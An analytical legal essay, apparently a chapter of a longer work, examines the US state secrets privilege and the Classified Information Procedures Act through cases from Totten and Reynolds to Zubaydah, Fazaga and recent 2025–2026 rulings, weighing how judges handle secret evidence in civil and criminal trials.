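A judge can at least avoid letting an interested party choose the sample. In February 2026, Judge William Porter had to decide who would search the phone, laptops and other devices of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. Federal agents had seized them while investigating a contractor accused of illegally retaining and transmitting defence information. The Justice Department proposed that a "filter team" of its own staff search them and pick out what the investigators could see. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rejects DOJ request to search Washington Post reporter's electronic devices*, Porter compared this to "leaving the government's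 fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", refused the request and said the court would do the sorting.

The case is nearly the reverse of a secrecy claim, because the reporter owned the material and the government wanted to look through it, but Porter's reasoning still applies. He wrote that a filter team might err through neglect, malice or honest disagreement, and that the danger grows when its institution has a stake in the result. He also had recent reason for caution, because the government's warrant application had not mentioned a federal law that restricts searches for journalists' work, or told him that Natanson was not a target of the investigation. He wrote that he would at least have asked more questions if he had known about the law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had supported Natanson in court, but the complaint about the omissions comes from Porter's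 own opinion.

### Separating the secret parts

A judge who has read the documents can let in the parts that reveal nothing secret. She might black out the name of a radar and leave the paragraph about a skipped repair. In *Ellsberg*, Edwards said that courts must separate sensitive from harmless information whenever possible, and the names of the Attorneys General in that case show that this can matter. Of the four choices, only this one directly helps a plaintiff whose evidence is in the same file as a real secret.

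To do it, however, the judge must know which parts are harmless, and the mosaic theory can make that hard to tell. In *Halkin*, the plaintiffs argued that the government could admit intercepting their messages without revealing how it had done so. Robb called this naive. Each plaintiff knew which routes his messages had taken, and so did the foreign organisations he wrote to. If the government confirmed intercepting everyone who had sent cables through Paris and nobody who had used London, a foreign intelligence service could compare the two groups and work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb likened modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of harmless-looking pieces.

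Some courts have gone further. Elsea and Liu cite *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that judges cannot order the government to separate out innocent-looking information if it forms part of a classified mosaic. On that view, the mosaic theory prevents judges from ordering separation, their most useful option, when secret and harmless facts are mixed together.

### How much to trust the government

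In *Halkin*, the D.C. Circuit held that courts should give "utmost deference" to claims about military or diplomatic secrets. The main argument for this deference is that judges lack the knowledge to contradict officials. A judge sees one document in one case, while an intelligence analyst may know of twenty others that make it revealing. If the judge wrongly orders disclosure, nobody can make the information secret again.

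Bazelon answered that judges routinely decide technical questions outside their experience, and that the Supreme Court had in 1972 rejected a similar argument about the complexity of domestic security cases. Congress had rejected it too, when it gave judges the power to review classification over President Gerald Ford's objection that they had no particular expertise. Bazelon also pointed out that a Senate committee had already published a great deal about SHAMROCK, one of the programs in *Halkin*, under which the agency collected telegrams entering and leaving the country. In another lawsuit, the government had admitted that the agency acquired six of a man's messages. The plaintiffs had raised that admission before the panel, and Robb had answered that the government was free to allow such a disclosure in one case and refuse it in another.

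The judges in *Halkin* all had access to far more of the evidence than the plaintiffs did, but they still disagreed, largely over how much credit to give the agency's word. The trial judge read the affidavits and heard the secret testimony. He accepted the privilege for MINARET, a program that searched foreign signals for names on watchlists, but not for SHAMROCK, because so much about it was public. The appeals panel read the secret material and upheld the privilege for both programs. Bazelon read the secret affidavits and accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief".

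A judge who reads the material privately must still decide how much to defer to the government. If she starts with a strong presumption in its favour, she may learn little that changes her mind.

The mosaic theory deserves the most weight when the government spells out the inference it fears. Robb did that on the public record, and a reader with no intelligence training can follow his reasoning and look for flaws in it. A bare warning that some unnamed analyst might learn something deserves less weight, because it could be made about any fact. In *Ellsberg*, the government could not offer even a speculative account of how the names of past Attorneys General would help an enemy, and its claim of privilege over those names failed. A judge can ask for each step of the argument without an intelligence officer's expertise, though she may need help spotting a weak one.

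### Secrets that are already public

Sometimes the government wants to withhold information that newspapers, foreign courts and retired officials have already described, as in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, says that the CIA held and tortured him in Poland in 2002 and 2003. According to SCOTUSblog, the United States wrongly believed he was a senior member of al-Qaeda when he was captured in Pakistan. Polish prosecutors were investigating Polish officials' part in his treatment, and he asked an American court to order two former CIA contractors who had helped devise the interrogation program to testify for that investigation.

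The government claimed the privilege and submitted a declaration from the CIA's director, Mike Pompeo, who said that confirming or denying a Polish site would harm relations with foreign intelligence services. By then a former Polish president had acknowledged the site, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that Poland cooperated with the CIA. A federal appeals court in California concluded that a fact must be secret to be a state secret. It sent the case back so the trial judge could try to separate what the contractors could safely discuss from what they could not.

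The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that confirmation from an insider differs in kind from press reports or even a foreign court's findings, because it leaves almost no doubt. The contractors no longer worked for the CIA, but they had been so central to the program that their testimony would amount to the agency's own. Pompeo had argued that foreign services cooperate on the understanding that the CIA will never confirm their cooperation. The majority accepted this and thought Zubaydah's need was small, because he had said he did not need the contractors to establish the location.

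This makes sense, because a foreign service deciding whether to work with the CIA will care whether the agency keeps quiet after a leak, and a leak does not release the agency from its promise. The appeals court had answered that Polish investigators were themselves seeking the information, but prosecutors in Krakow could not release the CIA from an understanding with Polish intelligence officers, let alone with another country's.

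Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that the justices should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens". He argued, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that nothing in the record suggested that acknowledging "what the world already knows to be true" would create a reasonable danger of additional harm. He also thought the contractors, who had testified in other proceedings without a claim of privilege, could describe Zubaydah's treatment using code words for the place. Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority that the location was privileged, but she would have let Zubaydah rephrase his questions to leave Poland out.

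Kagan's solution seems the best of the three. It protects the promise to foreign services, and it takes Zubaydah at his word that he wanted to establish what the contractors did to him, not where. But everyone would know why the Polish prosecutors wanted the answers and which months the questions covered, so the testimony might confirm the location anyway. Breyer's opinion treated the original questions as inseparable from Poland.

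Elsea and Liu point out that the majority avoided saying how much deference judges generally owe the government, or when they should examine evidence to separate the secret parts from the rest. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have had judges consider the plaintiff's need first, and they thought Zubaydah's was so weak that his request failed on that ground alone. If lower courts adopted this order, a judge could dispose of many claims without seriously examining the danger of disclosure. Six justices voted to dismiss Zubaydah's request, though Breyer left open whether Zubaydah might file a different one.

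## What happens to the lawsuit when the evidence is removed

Once a judge accepts a claim of privilege, neither side may use the evidence. With an ordinary privilege, the parties then carry on with whatever evidence they have left. This happened in *Reynolds*, where the widows were free to go to trial without the accident report. But judges have also dismissed whole lawsuits because of a secret. Berzon (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *Fazaga v. FBI*, noted that no statute or rule of procedure provides for such dismissals and that judges created the remedy themselves.

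*Fazaga*, the suit by Muslims in California in which Attorney General Holder claimed the privilege, has raised most of the questions about dismissal. In 2006 and 2007 the FBI paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to pose as a convert to Islam and gather information on Muslims in Southern California. The plaintiffs say that he recorded hundreds of hours of video and left behind car keys with a hidden recorder to pick up conversations after he walked away. They also say that he tried to incite violence, and that members of the community then reported him to the FBI and won a restraining order against him. In 2009 the FBI disclosed in an unrelated prosecution that he had been its informant.

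Three men sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the state secrets privilege over whom the FBI had investigated, why, and how. The government then asked the judge to dismiss the religious discrimination claims before anyone had produced evidence.

### The questions in order

A judge who receives such a request has up to four questions to answer.

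1. Is the very subject of the suit a state secret? If so, she dismisses it at the outset under the Totten bar, whatever evidence either side has.
2. Can the plaintiff make a basic case without the privileged evidence, meaning one strong enough to win if nobody answered it? If not, he loses. According to Elsea and Liu, the war protesters in *Halkin* lost because they could not establish unlawful surveillance without the secret material, although they had some public evidence that the CIA had targeted them.
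3. Would the privileged evidence have given the defendant a valid defence? If so, the judge dismisses the suit, because a trial without that evidence would be unfair. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant said that the bureau had rejected him over his father's politics, and he had enough circumstantial evidence to persuade a jury. The appeals judges read the bureau's secret explanation, which had nothing to do with the father's politics. They ended the case because they would not help a jury reach a conclusion that they knew to be false.
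4. Would any trial create an unacceptable risk of exposing the secret? In *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), a covert CIA officer sued the agency for racial discrimination. The appeals court held that the case would inevitably centre on how the agency operates, and dismissed it.

If the suit survives all four questions, it continues without the evidence. The answers can depend on where the plaintiff sues, because the Supreme Court has never said exactly when a judge may dismiss a case under *Reynolds*, and the regional appeals courts differ.

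### Contracts that nobody may discuss

The Totten bar comes from a suit over a Union spy's wages. Enoch Totten brought it for the estate of William Lloyd, who said that President Lincoln had hired him in July 1861 to gather intelligence in the Confederacy for $200 a month. The government reimbursed only his expenses. A lower court found that Lloyd had served under such a contract, but in 1876 the Supreme Court refused to enforce it. Justice Stephen Field wrote that the law forbids any suit whose trial would "inevitably lead to the disclosure" of confidential matters, and that the existence of a contract to spy is itself confidential.

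The Court's published opinion described the arrangement, and both men were dead, so the ruling can hardly have protected that secret. It served instead to reassure later recruits.

In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a married couple said they had spied for the United States during the Cold War and that the CIA had broken a promise to support them for life. An appeals court thought the agency should have to make a formal claim under *Reynolds*. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that no court may hear a case that the plaintiff can win only by proving a secret espionage relationship. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that even a small chance of exposure in court might deter people from spying. He also worried about "graymail", in which a former spy threatens to sue so that the agency will pay him to keep quiet.

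In 2011, the Court applied the same reasoning to a weapons contract. The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas (later part of Boeing) to build a stealth attack aircraft, the A-12, at a fixed price. In 1991 it cancelled the contract, saying the companies had fallen too far behind, and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies answered that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth technology that they needed to do the work. The government then claimed the state secrets privilege over that knowledge. Classified information leaked at least twice during discovery.

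Scalia (2011), in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*, wrote for a unanimous Court that neither side could have a judgment. The companies had a plausible defence to the Navy's claim, but a court could not try it without exposing secrets. Enforcing the claim without hearing the defence would be unfair, so the Court left both sides "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door". Scalia reasoned that both must have known that secrecy might prevent a court from settling a dispute over their work. He admitted that this was "rough, very rough, equity".

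### Who gains when nothing changes

Leaving the parties where they stand helps whoever holds the money or property in dispute. The contractors kept the $1.35 billion. But they had spent $3.88 billion on the aircraft and received $2.7 billion, according to the ABA Journal, and they could not recover the difference either. (In 2014 they settled, agreeing to give the Navy $400 million.)

This symmetry is unusual because in most state secrets cases the government is the defendant or is protecting one. A plaintiff sues to change something, so a court that changes nothing has in practice ruled against him. Lloyd had already done his spying when the government declined to pay for it. The owner of the identification software, whose patent and copyright suit Lidgett reported in August 2026, likewise leaves court with nothing, even if the government copied the software.

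The government also chooses when to claim the privilege. It can claim it when it is a defendant and dismissal helps, and be more cautious when it is a plaintiff and dismissal would end its own claim. *General Dynamics* is valuable mainly because it means the government can lose something by keeping evidence secret when it sues. In a criminal case, it can lose the whole prosecution.

Scalia's justification also depends on the plaintiff having made an agreement knowing that a court might refuse to hear his complaint. A defence contractor can raise its price to cover that risk, and a spy can at least ask for his money in advance, but people whom the government seizes or watches have made no such agreement.

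### Torture and rendition

Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said police in Macedonia seized him at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan. He said his captors beat him and held him for months, then left him on a road in Albania after realising they had the wrong man. He sued George Tenet, the agency's former director, and several companies that he said had supplied the aircraft and crew.

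The government intervened and claimed the privilege, and in 2007 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, upheld the dismissal of El-Masri's suit. President George W. Bush had by then publicly acknowledged that the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons. But the judges distinguished the programme's existence from the facts El-Masri needed to prove. To hold Tenet liable, he would have to show how the CIA staffed and supervised its most sensitive operations. Tenet and the companies could not defend themselves without revealing the same information. The Supreme Court declined to hear El-Masri's appeal.

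In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Khaled El-Masri's account, held Macedonia responsible for his mistreatment, and awarded him €60,000. The ruling weakens the claim that nobody could establish what happened to him without the CIA's files. But because the case was against Macedonia, the court did not have to decide what Tenet had personally known or ordered, which was the harder part of the American lawsuit.

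Five other men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA sent them to be tortured. They had a good deal of public evidence. The government intervened before the company answered the complaint, and the trial judge dismissed the suit because its subject was a state secret.

In April 2009, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, revived the lawsuit. *Appeals Court Curbs Use of State Secrets Privilege* (Aftergood, 2009) reported that they told the government to claim the privilege over particular pieces of evidence, not over a whole topic. They also refused to treat all classified information as state secrets, since that would encourage a President to classify embarrassing facts to keep them out of court.

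The ruling stood for about sixteen months, until a larger panel of the same court dismissed the case, *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, by six votes to five in September 2010. Judge Raymond Fisher, whose majority opinion did not rely on the Totten bar, assumed that the men might be able to make their basic case from public sources. But he thought that any attempt by the company to defend itself, and any questioning of its witnesses, would come so close to secrets that no judge could reliably keep them out. He said that such dismissals should be rare, and suggested that the government could compensate the men voluntarily or that Congress could investigate.

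Judge Michael Hawkins, writing for the five dissenters, thought the dismissal premature. He would have let the plaintiffs try to prove their case with nonsecret evidence and required the government to object to specific items as they came up. He also saw little use in sending the men to seek relief from the branch of government they accused of having them tortured.

The majority was concerned about a real problem. If a lawyer asks a Jeppesen employee who ordered a flight and the government objects, the objection itself suggests an answer. Over many flights, those answers could together reveal a secret. But a judge can stop the case if it reaches that point, and she cannot know in advance whether it will. Dismissing the case early leaves the plaintiff no chance to show that the problem was manageable. The court split by one vote, and the dissent probably had the better view.

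The government can also use the privilege to end a lawsuit between private parties. Victor Restis, a Greek shipowner, sued an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, for defamation after it accused him of doing business with Iran in violation of sanctions. In 2014 the government intervened, claimed the state secrets privilege and asked the court to dismiss the case. It would not say publicly which agency's secrets were involved, or why a private group's files might contain them. Judge Edgardo Ramos read the government's secret explanation, met its lawyers without the other side present, and dismissed *Restis v. United Against Nuclear Iran* in March 2015.

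The group therefore never had to prove its accusation, and Restis had no chance to refute it. Only Ramos could check that the right department head had claimed the privilege, as *Reynolds* requires, because Restis did not know which department it was. Restis had signed no contract with the government and was not suing it, so the reasoning about risks that a plaintiff accepts does not apply to him.

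### Proving that someone was listening

A plaintiff in federal court must show that the defendant's conduct has harmed him personally, a requirement called standing. Someone who sues over secret surveillance must therefore prove that the government watched him, and the proof is usually in the government's files.

In 2004 the Treasury Department mistakenly gave a top secret document to lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity with an office in Oregon. The lawyers took it as evidence that the National Security Agency had listened to their calls without a warrant. The FBI got the document back, and the charity sued. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that the surveillance programme was no longer a secret, because officials had discussed it so much in public, but that the document was privileged. The trial judge had allowed the lawyers to describe the document from memory, but the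 Ninth Circuit ruled this out too, because the description would reveal the same secret.

Another trial judge, Vaughn Walker, then ruled that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had displaced the privilege. This 1978 law, known as FISA, set up a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence, and it lets people sue over illegal ones. Without the secret document, the charity used public evidence to persuade Walker that the government had monitored it without a warrant. He awarded two of its lawyers about $20,000 each in damages, plus roughly $2.5 million in legal fees. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit threw out the damages and the fees because Congress had not clearly consented to such claims for money against the government.

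The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged Upstream, a programme in which the National Security Agency collects communications from the main cables of the internet. Wikimedia argued that its users' enormous traffic crossed every international link, so an agency that copied traffic at even one of them must have copied some of Wikimedia's. In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), the Fourth Circuit accepted that this argument raised a genuine factual dispute, but still ended the case. Judge Albert Diaz reasoned that the agency could not present its full defence without revealing how Upstream worked.

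Wikimedia had evidence that a court considered good enough to test, but it lost because the government could not safely test it. Diaz did not require the government to show that its defence would succeed. It is doubtful how far his reasoning binds anyone. According to *Brief in Opposition* (Wang, Danforth-Scott and colleagues, 2025), filed by the *Fazaga* plaintiffs' lawyers, government lawyers later told the Supreme Court that it was the view of a single judge and set no precedent.

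### May a judge use the secret to decide who is right?

The trial judge in *Fazaga* dismissed the religious discrimination claims in 2012. He had read secret declarations and concluded that the government would inevitably need privileged information to show that it had proper reasons for its investigations. He also dismissed a claim of unlawful searches on the same ground, although the government had not asked him to.

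In 2020 the Ninth Circuit relied on FISA to revive much of the case. Under the Act, when the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, a judge privately reads the surveillance records and decides whether the surveillance was lawful. The court held that this procedure replaced the privilege in suits over electronic surveillance. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in March 2022.

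Alito (2022), in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga*, reasoned that FISA preserves the privilege because the statute does not mention it, and courts should presume that Congress keeps old judge-made rules unless it says otherwise. The two procedures also differ. Under FISA, the judge decides whether the surveillance was legal, while under *Reynolds* she decides whether disclosure would be dangerous. Elsea and Liu think the same reasoning would probably preserve the privilege under other statutes that let judges read classified evidence in private. The Court did not decide whether the trial judge had been right to dismiss the case. According to Constitutional Accountability Center's *CAC Reacts to Supreme Court Ruling in FBI v. Fazaga*, it also left open whether the privilege has any basis in the Constitution, which matters because Congress could more easily limit a purely judge-made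 privilege.

The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which had to decide when the loss of a defence justifies dismissal. In December 2024 Berzon wrote for the panel that the privileged evidence must establish a defence that would actually require judgment for the government, not just a plausible one. The trial judge should first let the plaintiffs make their case with public evidence, then read the government's evidence in private and decide whether it defeats their case. Berzon admitted that this was "unorthodox", but said that dismissing a possibly good claim because of a defence that might fail was unorthodox too. She reasoned that the government loses nothing when the court excludes a defence that would fail anyway.

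She took the test from the D.C. Circuit, which adopted it in 2007 when it revived part of a suit by Richard Horn, a drug agent who alleged that the government had tapped his phone in Burma.

The government asked the Supreme Court to overturn Berzon's ruling. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues argued that a privilege exists to take information out of a lawsuit, so a judge who uses that information to decide who wins defeats the privilege's purpose. They relied on the instruction in *Reynolds* that a court satisfied of the danger should not insist on an examination of the evidence, "even by the judge alone". They said that under Berzon's rule the government would have to either give a court its most sensitive files or abandon a good defence, and might pay to settle worthless claims. They also pointed to *General Dynamics*, where a plausible defence had been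 enough to stop the case.

The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Berzon had not ordered anyone to disclose anything. They argued that the government could keep its secrets and defend itself with its other evidence, but should have to justify the much greater benefit of dismissal. Wang and colleagues noted that judges already read classified documents privately in criminal, surveillance and freedom-of-information cases, and that the government had identified no harm from the D.C. Circuit's test in eighteen years. They argued that if secret evidence only had to be relevant to a defence, the government could end a suit over blatantly illegal conduct without showing that its defence had any merit.

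The plaintiffs have the stronger argument. The sentence from *Reynolds* concerns a judge deciding whether evidence is secret, in a case where the widows would have gone on to trial without it. It does not mean that the government may win the whole case on evidence no judge has weighed. The risk of letting a judge read the evidence privately also looks modest here, since the government had already given classified accounts to three levels of court over more than a decade without any becoming public. Those accounts only summarised the bureau's files, so Berzon's procedure might have exposed somewhat more. *General Dynamics* involved companies that had agreed to secret work, and the Court denied relief to both sides.

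A stronger objection to Berzon's procedure is that the plaintiffs could not see or answer the evidence against them, so a judge might believe an FBI report that a competent opponent could have quickly discredited. But the government's rule doesn't protect the plaintiffs either, since they would lose without anyone examining the report.

### The informant changes his story

The plaintiffs' account of what the FBI had told Monteilh to do came mostly from Monteilh himself, who signed declarations for them in 2010. In the summer of 2025, after the appeals court returned the case to the trial judge, he began emailing new statements to the lawyers on both sides. He said that his declarations were "50-60% lies" or half-truths, and that he had orchestrated the lawsuit to take revenge on the FBI for letting the authorities arrest and imprison him. He also said that the FBI had followed specific evidence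 about some members of the community and had not targeted Muslims as such. He confirmed the first three statements under oath at a hearing in July, according to Sauer and colleagues.

His new account fits the bureau's 2011 public statement that the operation focused on fewer than 25 people. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that he had not specified which parts of his sworn declarations were false, and agreed that the trial judge should investigate all his statements. Because he says he lied to a court out of revenge, he is a poor witness for either side.

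On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling and told it to send the case back to the trial judge to reconsider in light of the new facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The justices did not say whether Berzon's test was right. The D.C. Circuit still applies it, but the 2024 opinion that explained how to use it is no longer precedent for judges in the western states.

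The FBI expects to release most of Monteilh's recordings, with redactions. They could show where he went and whom he recorded, but may not show what his handlers told him to look for, which is the centre of the discrimination claim. If the plaintiffs cannot prove those instructions without him, they will lose for lack of public evidence, and the courts will not have to decide in this case whether a judge may weigh the secret evidence.

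## Secret evidence in criminal trials

When secrecy removes evidence from a civil suit, the plaintiff usually bears the loss. In a criminal trial, much of that risk falls on the government, which chose to bring the charges and can drop them. The accused also has rights that civil plaintiffs lack, including the right, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to any favourable evidence prosecutors hold that could change the result.

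Before 1980, prosecutors often had to decide whether to pursue a conviction without knowing which secrets would come out at trial. A former CIA officer could warn them that his defence would mean describing the agency's operations in open court. The judge might not rule on whether the jury could hear this evidence until the officer's lawyer asked about it at trial, when prosecutors could no longer drop the case quietly. Officials called such a threat graymail when a defendant used it to get the charges dropped, and Rehnquist later applied the word to former spies' lawsuits. In 1979 the Justice Department abandoned a perjury case against Robert Berrellez, an executive of the telephone company ITT accused of lying to the Senate about the company's activities in Chile, because it feared a trial would expose secrets.

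A defendant accused of graymail may honestly need the secrets for his defense. An officer charged with lying about an operation, for example, can hardly show that he told the truth without describing the operation. In October 1980 Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act, which moved disputes over secret evidence to the period before trial so that the government would know which secrets it would have to disclose if it went ahead with a prosecution. The Act did not require judges to decide whether a defendant was bluffing.

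### What the defence may see

The current *Classified Information Procedures Act* (U.S. Code, 2021) covers whatever the government has classified, so judges usually start from the official marking.

If prosecutors ask for a protective order covering the classified material they hand over, the judge must issue one under section 3 of the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA). Defence lawyers typically need a security clearance and read the papers in a secure room, and their clients may see less. In the prosecution of Donald Trump and two of his employees over classified documents kept at his Florida home, the employees' lawyers could review the classified evidence under strict security procedures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order following CIPA Section 3 supplemental briefing* (2023). Judge Aileen Cannon's *Order Granting Special Counsel's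 CIPA § 4 Motions* (2024) later allowed prosecutors to keep classified material from the employees personally, so the lawyers could not ask their clients what that material meant.

Section 4 covers classified material that prosecutors do not want to give even to a defense lawyer with a security clearance. On a "sufficient showing", the judge may let them delete classified items from a document, replace the document with a summary, or replace it with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge may also let them make the request in a written statement that only the judge reads. If the judge grants such a request, the court seals the statement and keeps it for the appeals judges.

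A substitute does not have to match the original exactly. In *United States v. Michel* (2022), a case against the musician Prakazrel Michel, the judge accepted this and also held that prosecutors could delete material that would not help the defence. Such deletions are reasonable when one paragraph of a report concerns the accused and forty concern somebody else, but the result depends on whether the judge can identify the relevant paragraph.

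### What the jury may hear

Section 5 requires a defendant who expects to reveal classified information before or during trial to notify the prosecutors and the court in writing and briefly describe the information. The deadline is 30 days before trial unless the judge sets another. If the defendant fails to give notice, the judge may bar him from using the information and from questioning witnesses about it.

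Giving notice shows prosecutors part of the defence in advance, but it can also burden the prosecution. Oliver North was a White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, which involved secret arms sales to Iran and secret support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In his trial, Judge Gesell's *Sealed Memorandum and Order re North's CIPA § 5 Notices* recorded that the defence had given notice of 300 classified documents. Prosecutors then had to consider the possible disclosure of each.

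Section 6 of the Classified Information Procedures Act sets up a hearing, which the judge holds in private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one could reveal secrets. Both sides argue about whether the evidence is relevant and admissible, and the judge rules on each item. If she decides the defendant may use an item, the government can offer a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. She must accept the substitute if it gives him "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the secret would. If she lets him use the secret, she must normally order prosecutors to show him what they expect to use to rebut it.

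If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses to release the secret, he can file an affidavit objecting to disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information. She must also dismiss the indictment, unless she finds that dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. In that case, she can impose a milder sanction by dismissing particular charges, finding against the government on the issue that the secret concerns, or excluding a witness's testimony. The government can appeal before the dismissal or milder sanction takes effect.

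In a criminal trial, the Attorney General can always keep the evidence secret, but the defendant can't be put at a disadvantage as a result. Under the state secrets privilege, the families in *Reynolds* lost their judgment because the Air Force was allowed to withhold a report. If the government had instead been prosecuting one of the mechanics, and a judge had found that he needed the same report, withholding it could have ended the prosecution.

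### The case against Joseph Fernandez

Joseph Fernandez ran the CIA's station in Costa Rica in the 1980s. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the Iran-Contra affair, charged him with lying to investigators about his part in supplying the Contras, including his work on a secret airstrip. Fernandez said he needed to describe CIA facilities in the region and several projects in Costa Rica to show the jury that he had told the truth.

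Judge Claude Hilton, following the Act's steps, ruled that the information was relevant. He rejected the proposed substitutes because they would have left the jury with too little context to judge whether Fernandez had lied. In November 1989 Attorney General Dick Thornburgh filed an affidavit refusing disclosure, and Hilton dismissed all the charges. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 1990.

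Fernandez went free without a jury deciding whether he was guilty. Walsh protested that much of the information was already public, and if he was right, the country gave up a trial to protect very little. The case also exposes a weakness in the Act, because an Attorney General who would rather see a prosecution fail can use secrecy to end it. Having to choose between keeping a secret and winning a conviction restrains the government only if the official who controls the secret also wants the conviction. Walsh wanted to try Fernandez, but Thornburgh controlled the secrets and answered to an administration with little to gain from another Iran-Contra trial.

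The loss can also be partial. In January 1989 Walsh dropped the two broadest charges against North, including conspiracy, because the administration would not release classified material that their trial required. North went to trial on the remaining charges. (A jury convicted him on three, but an appeals court later undid the result for reasons unrelated to classified evidence.)

Fernandez and North had leverage because they already knew the secrets. Most defendants in terrorism cases have never worked for an intelligence agency and lack that knowledge. The evidence they need may be in files they cannot describe.

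### Statements in place of witnesses

Unlike most people without access to government secrets, Zacarias Moussaoui could name the evidence he wanted. The government charged him with conspiring in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he asked for the testimony of captured al-Qaeda members, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the attacks. They could say whether he had been part of the plot. The United States was holding them in secret and would not let his lawyers question them.

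Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered depositions by video link. The government refused and offered written summaries of what the men had told interrogators. She found the summaries inadequate, and in October 2003 she barred prosecutors from seeking the death penalty and from arguing that Moussaoui had known of or taken part in the September 11 plot.

The Fourth Circuit reversed those penalties in 2004. The judges agreed that the witnesses could help Moussaoui, and that the government had to accept a penalty if it would neither produce them nor supply an adequate substitute for their testimony. They did not think the Classified Information Procedures Act strictly covered the testimony of absent witnesses, but they borrowed its test for substitutes. They thought lawyers could assemble fair statements from the interrogation reports, since interrogators trying to stop further attacks had strong reason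 to record the answers accurately. Judge Roger Gregory dissented in part and would have kept the death penalty out of the case.

Moussaoui pleaded guilty in 2005, so jurors only had to decide his sentence. His lawyers read them a long statement assembled from Mohammed's interrogations, in which Mohammed said Moussaoui was part of a planned later wave of attacks, not the September 11 plot. Moussaoui himself testified that he was supposed to fly a fifth plane into the White House. The jury did not agree on a death sentence, so he received life in prison. The substitute statement probably helped him, since three jurors recorded that he had known little of the plot.

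The substitute for Mohammed's testimony was still weaker than a live witness, because jurors could not watch him answer and nobody could ask him a follow-up question. The appeals judges had also reasoned about the interrogators' motives without a full account of their methods. The CIA had waterboarded Mohammed 183 times in March 2003, according to a Justice Department memo released in 2009. A person may say anything to stop such treatment, even if the interrogator wants accurate answers. In 2007 prosecutors told the courts that CIA declarations in the case had wrongly denied that the agency had any recordings of the interrogations at issue. The agency had since found two videotapes and an audio tape.

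Prosecutors sometimes want to show jurors secret evidence without revealing it to the public. Under the "silent witness rule", the witness and jurors hold a key card that matches code words to the real names or places, and the witness testifies in open court about "Country A". Judges have been wary of the rule because defence lawyers must cross-examine in the same code, and the public cannot follow an argument about whether a fact was really secret without hearing the fact. Prosecutors proposed using the rule for much of the trial of Steven Rosen, a pro-Israel lobbyist accused of passing on defence information. Judge T. S. Ellis III refused. He later allowed it for four minutes and six seconds of a recorded conversation, after finding that the reason for secrecy was overriding, that no alternative would work, that the restriction was as narrow as possible, and that the defence could still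 make substantially the same case. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009, before a jury had heard any of the evidence.

A defendant must at least see the evidence the jury sees. At the trial of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, an American convicted of plotting with al-Qaeda, jurors received complete documents while he received redacted copies. The Fourth Circuit held in 2008 that this violated his right to confront the evidence against him, but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was so strong.

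### A judge who does not know the defence

Section 6 protects the defence only if the defence knows that a piece of evidence exists. Under section 4, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them withhold evidence that the defence does not know about, usually in a proceeding that only they and the judge attend. If the judge approves, the prosecution can go ahead without disclosing the evidence.

In *United States v. Lemma*, an espionage prosecution in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge John Bates laid out the test for withholding secret material from the defence in October 2025. He asked whether the ordinary rules would require prosecutors to hand over the material, whether the government had a "colorable" (plausible) claim of secrecy, and whether the material was at least helpful to the defence. The government carries the burden on secrecy and the defendant carries it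 on the other two points, even though he cannot see the material. Judges therefore give him the benefit of the doubt on helpfulness. The appeals court in Washington has not decided whether prosecutors may sometimes withhold even helpful material that *Brady* does not cover.

Abraham Lemma's lawyers argued that they were better placed than the judge to know what evidence would help the defence. Judge Bates agreed but still refused to let them see the government's request to withhold classified evidence, because showing the defence a secret to decide whether they may see it would defeat the purpose of withholding it. Judge Cannon had refused the defence similar access in 2024, in her *Order denying defendants motions for access to government CIPA Section 4 filings*, though she called the defence's arguments compelling and the lawyers already had clearances.

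A hypothetical case shows what a judge can miss when reviewing withheld evidence. A defendant says he was at his uncle's bedside in Lahore on the day prosecutors place him at a meeting in Tehran. The withheld papers include an intercepted call in which a stranger complains about a hospital bill and mentions the patient's nephew. A judge looking for evidence about the plot would pass over the call, but the defendant's lawyer would recognize that it supports his alibi and want to go to trial.

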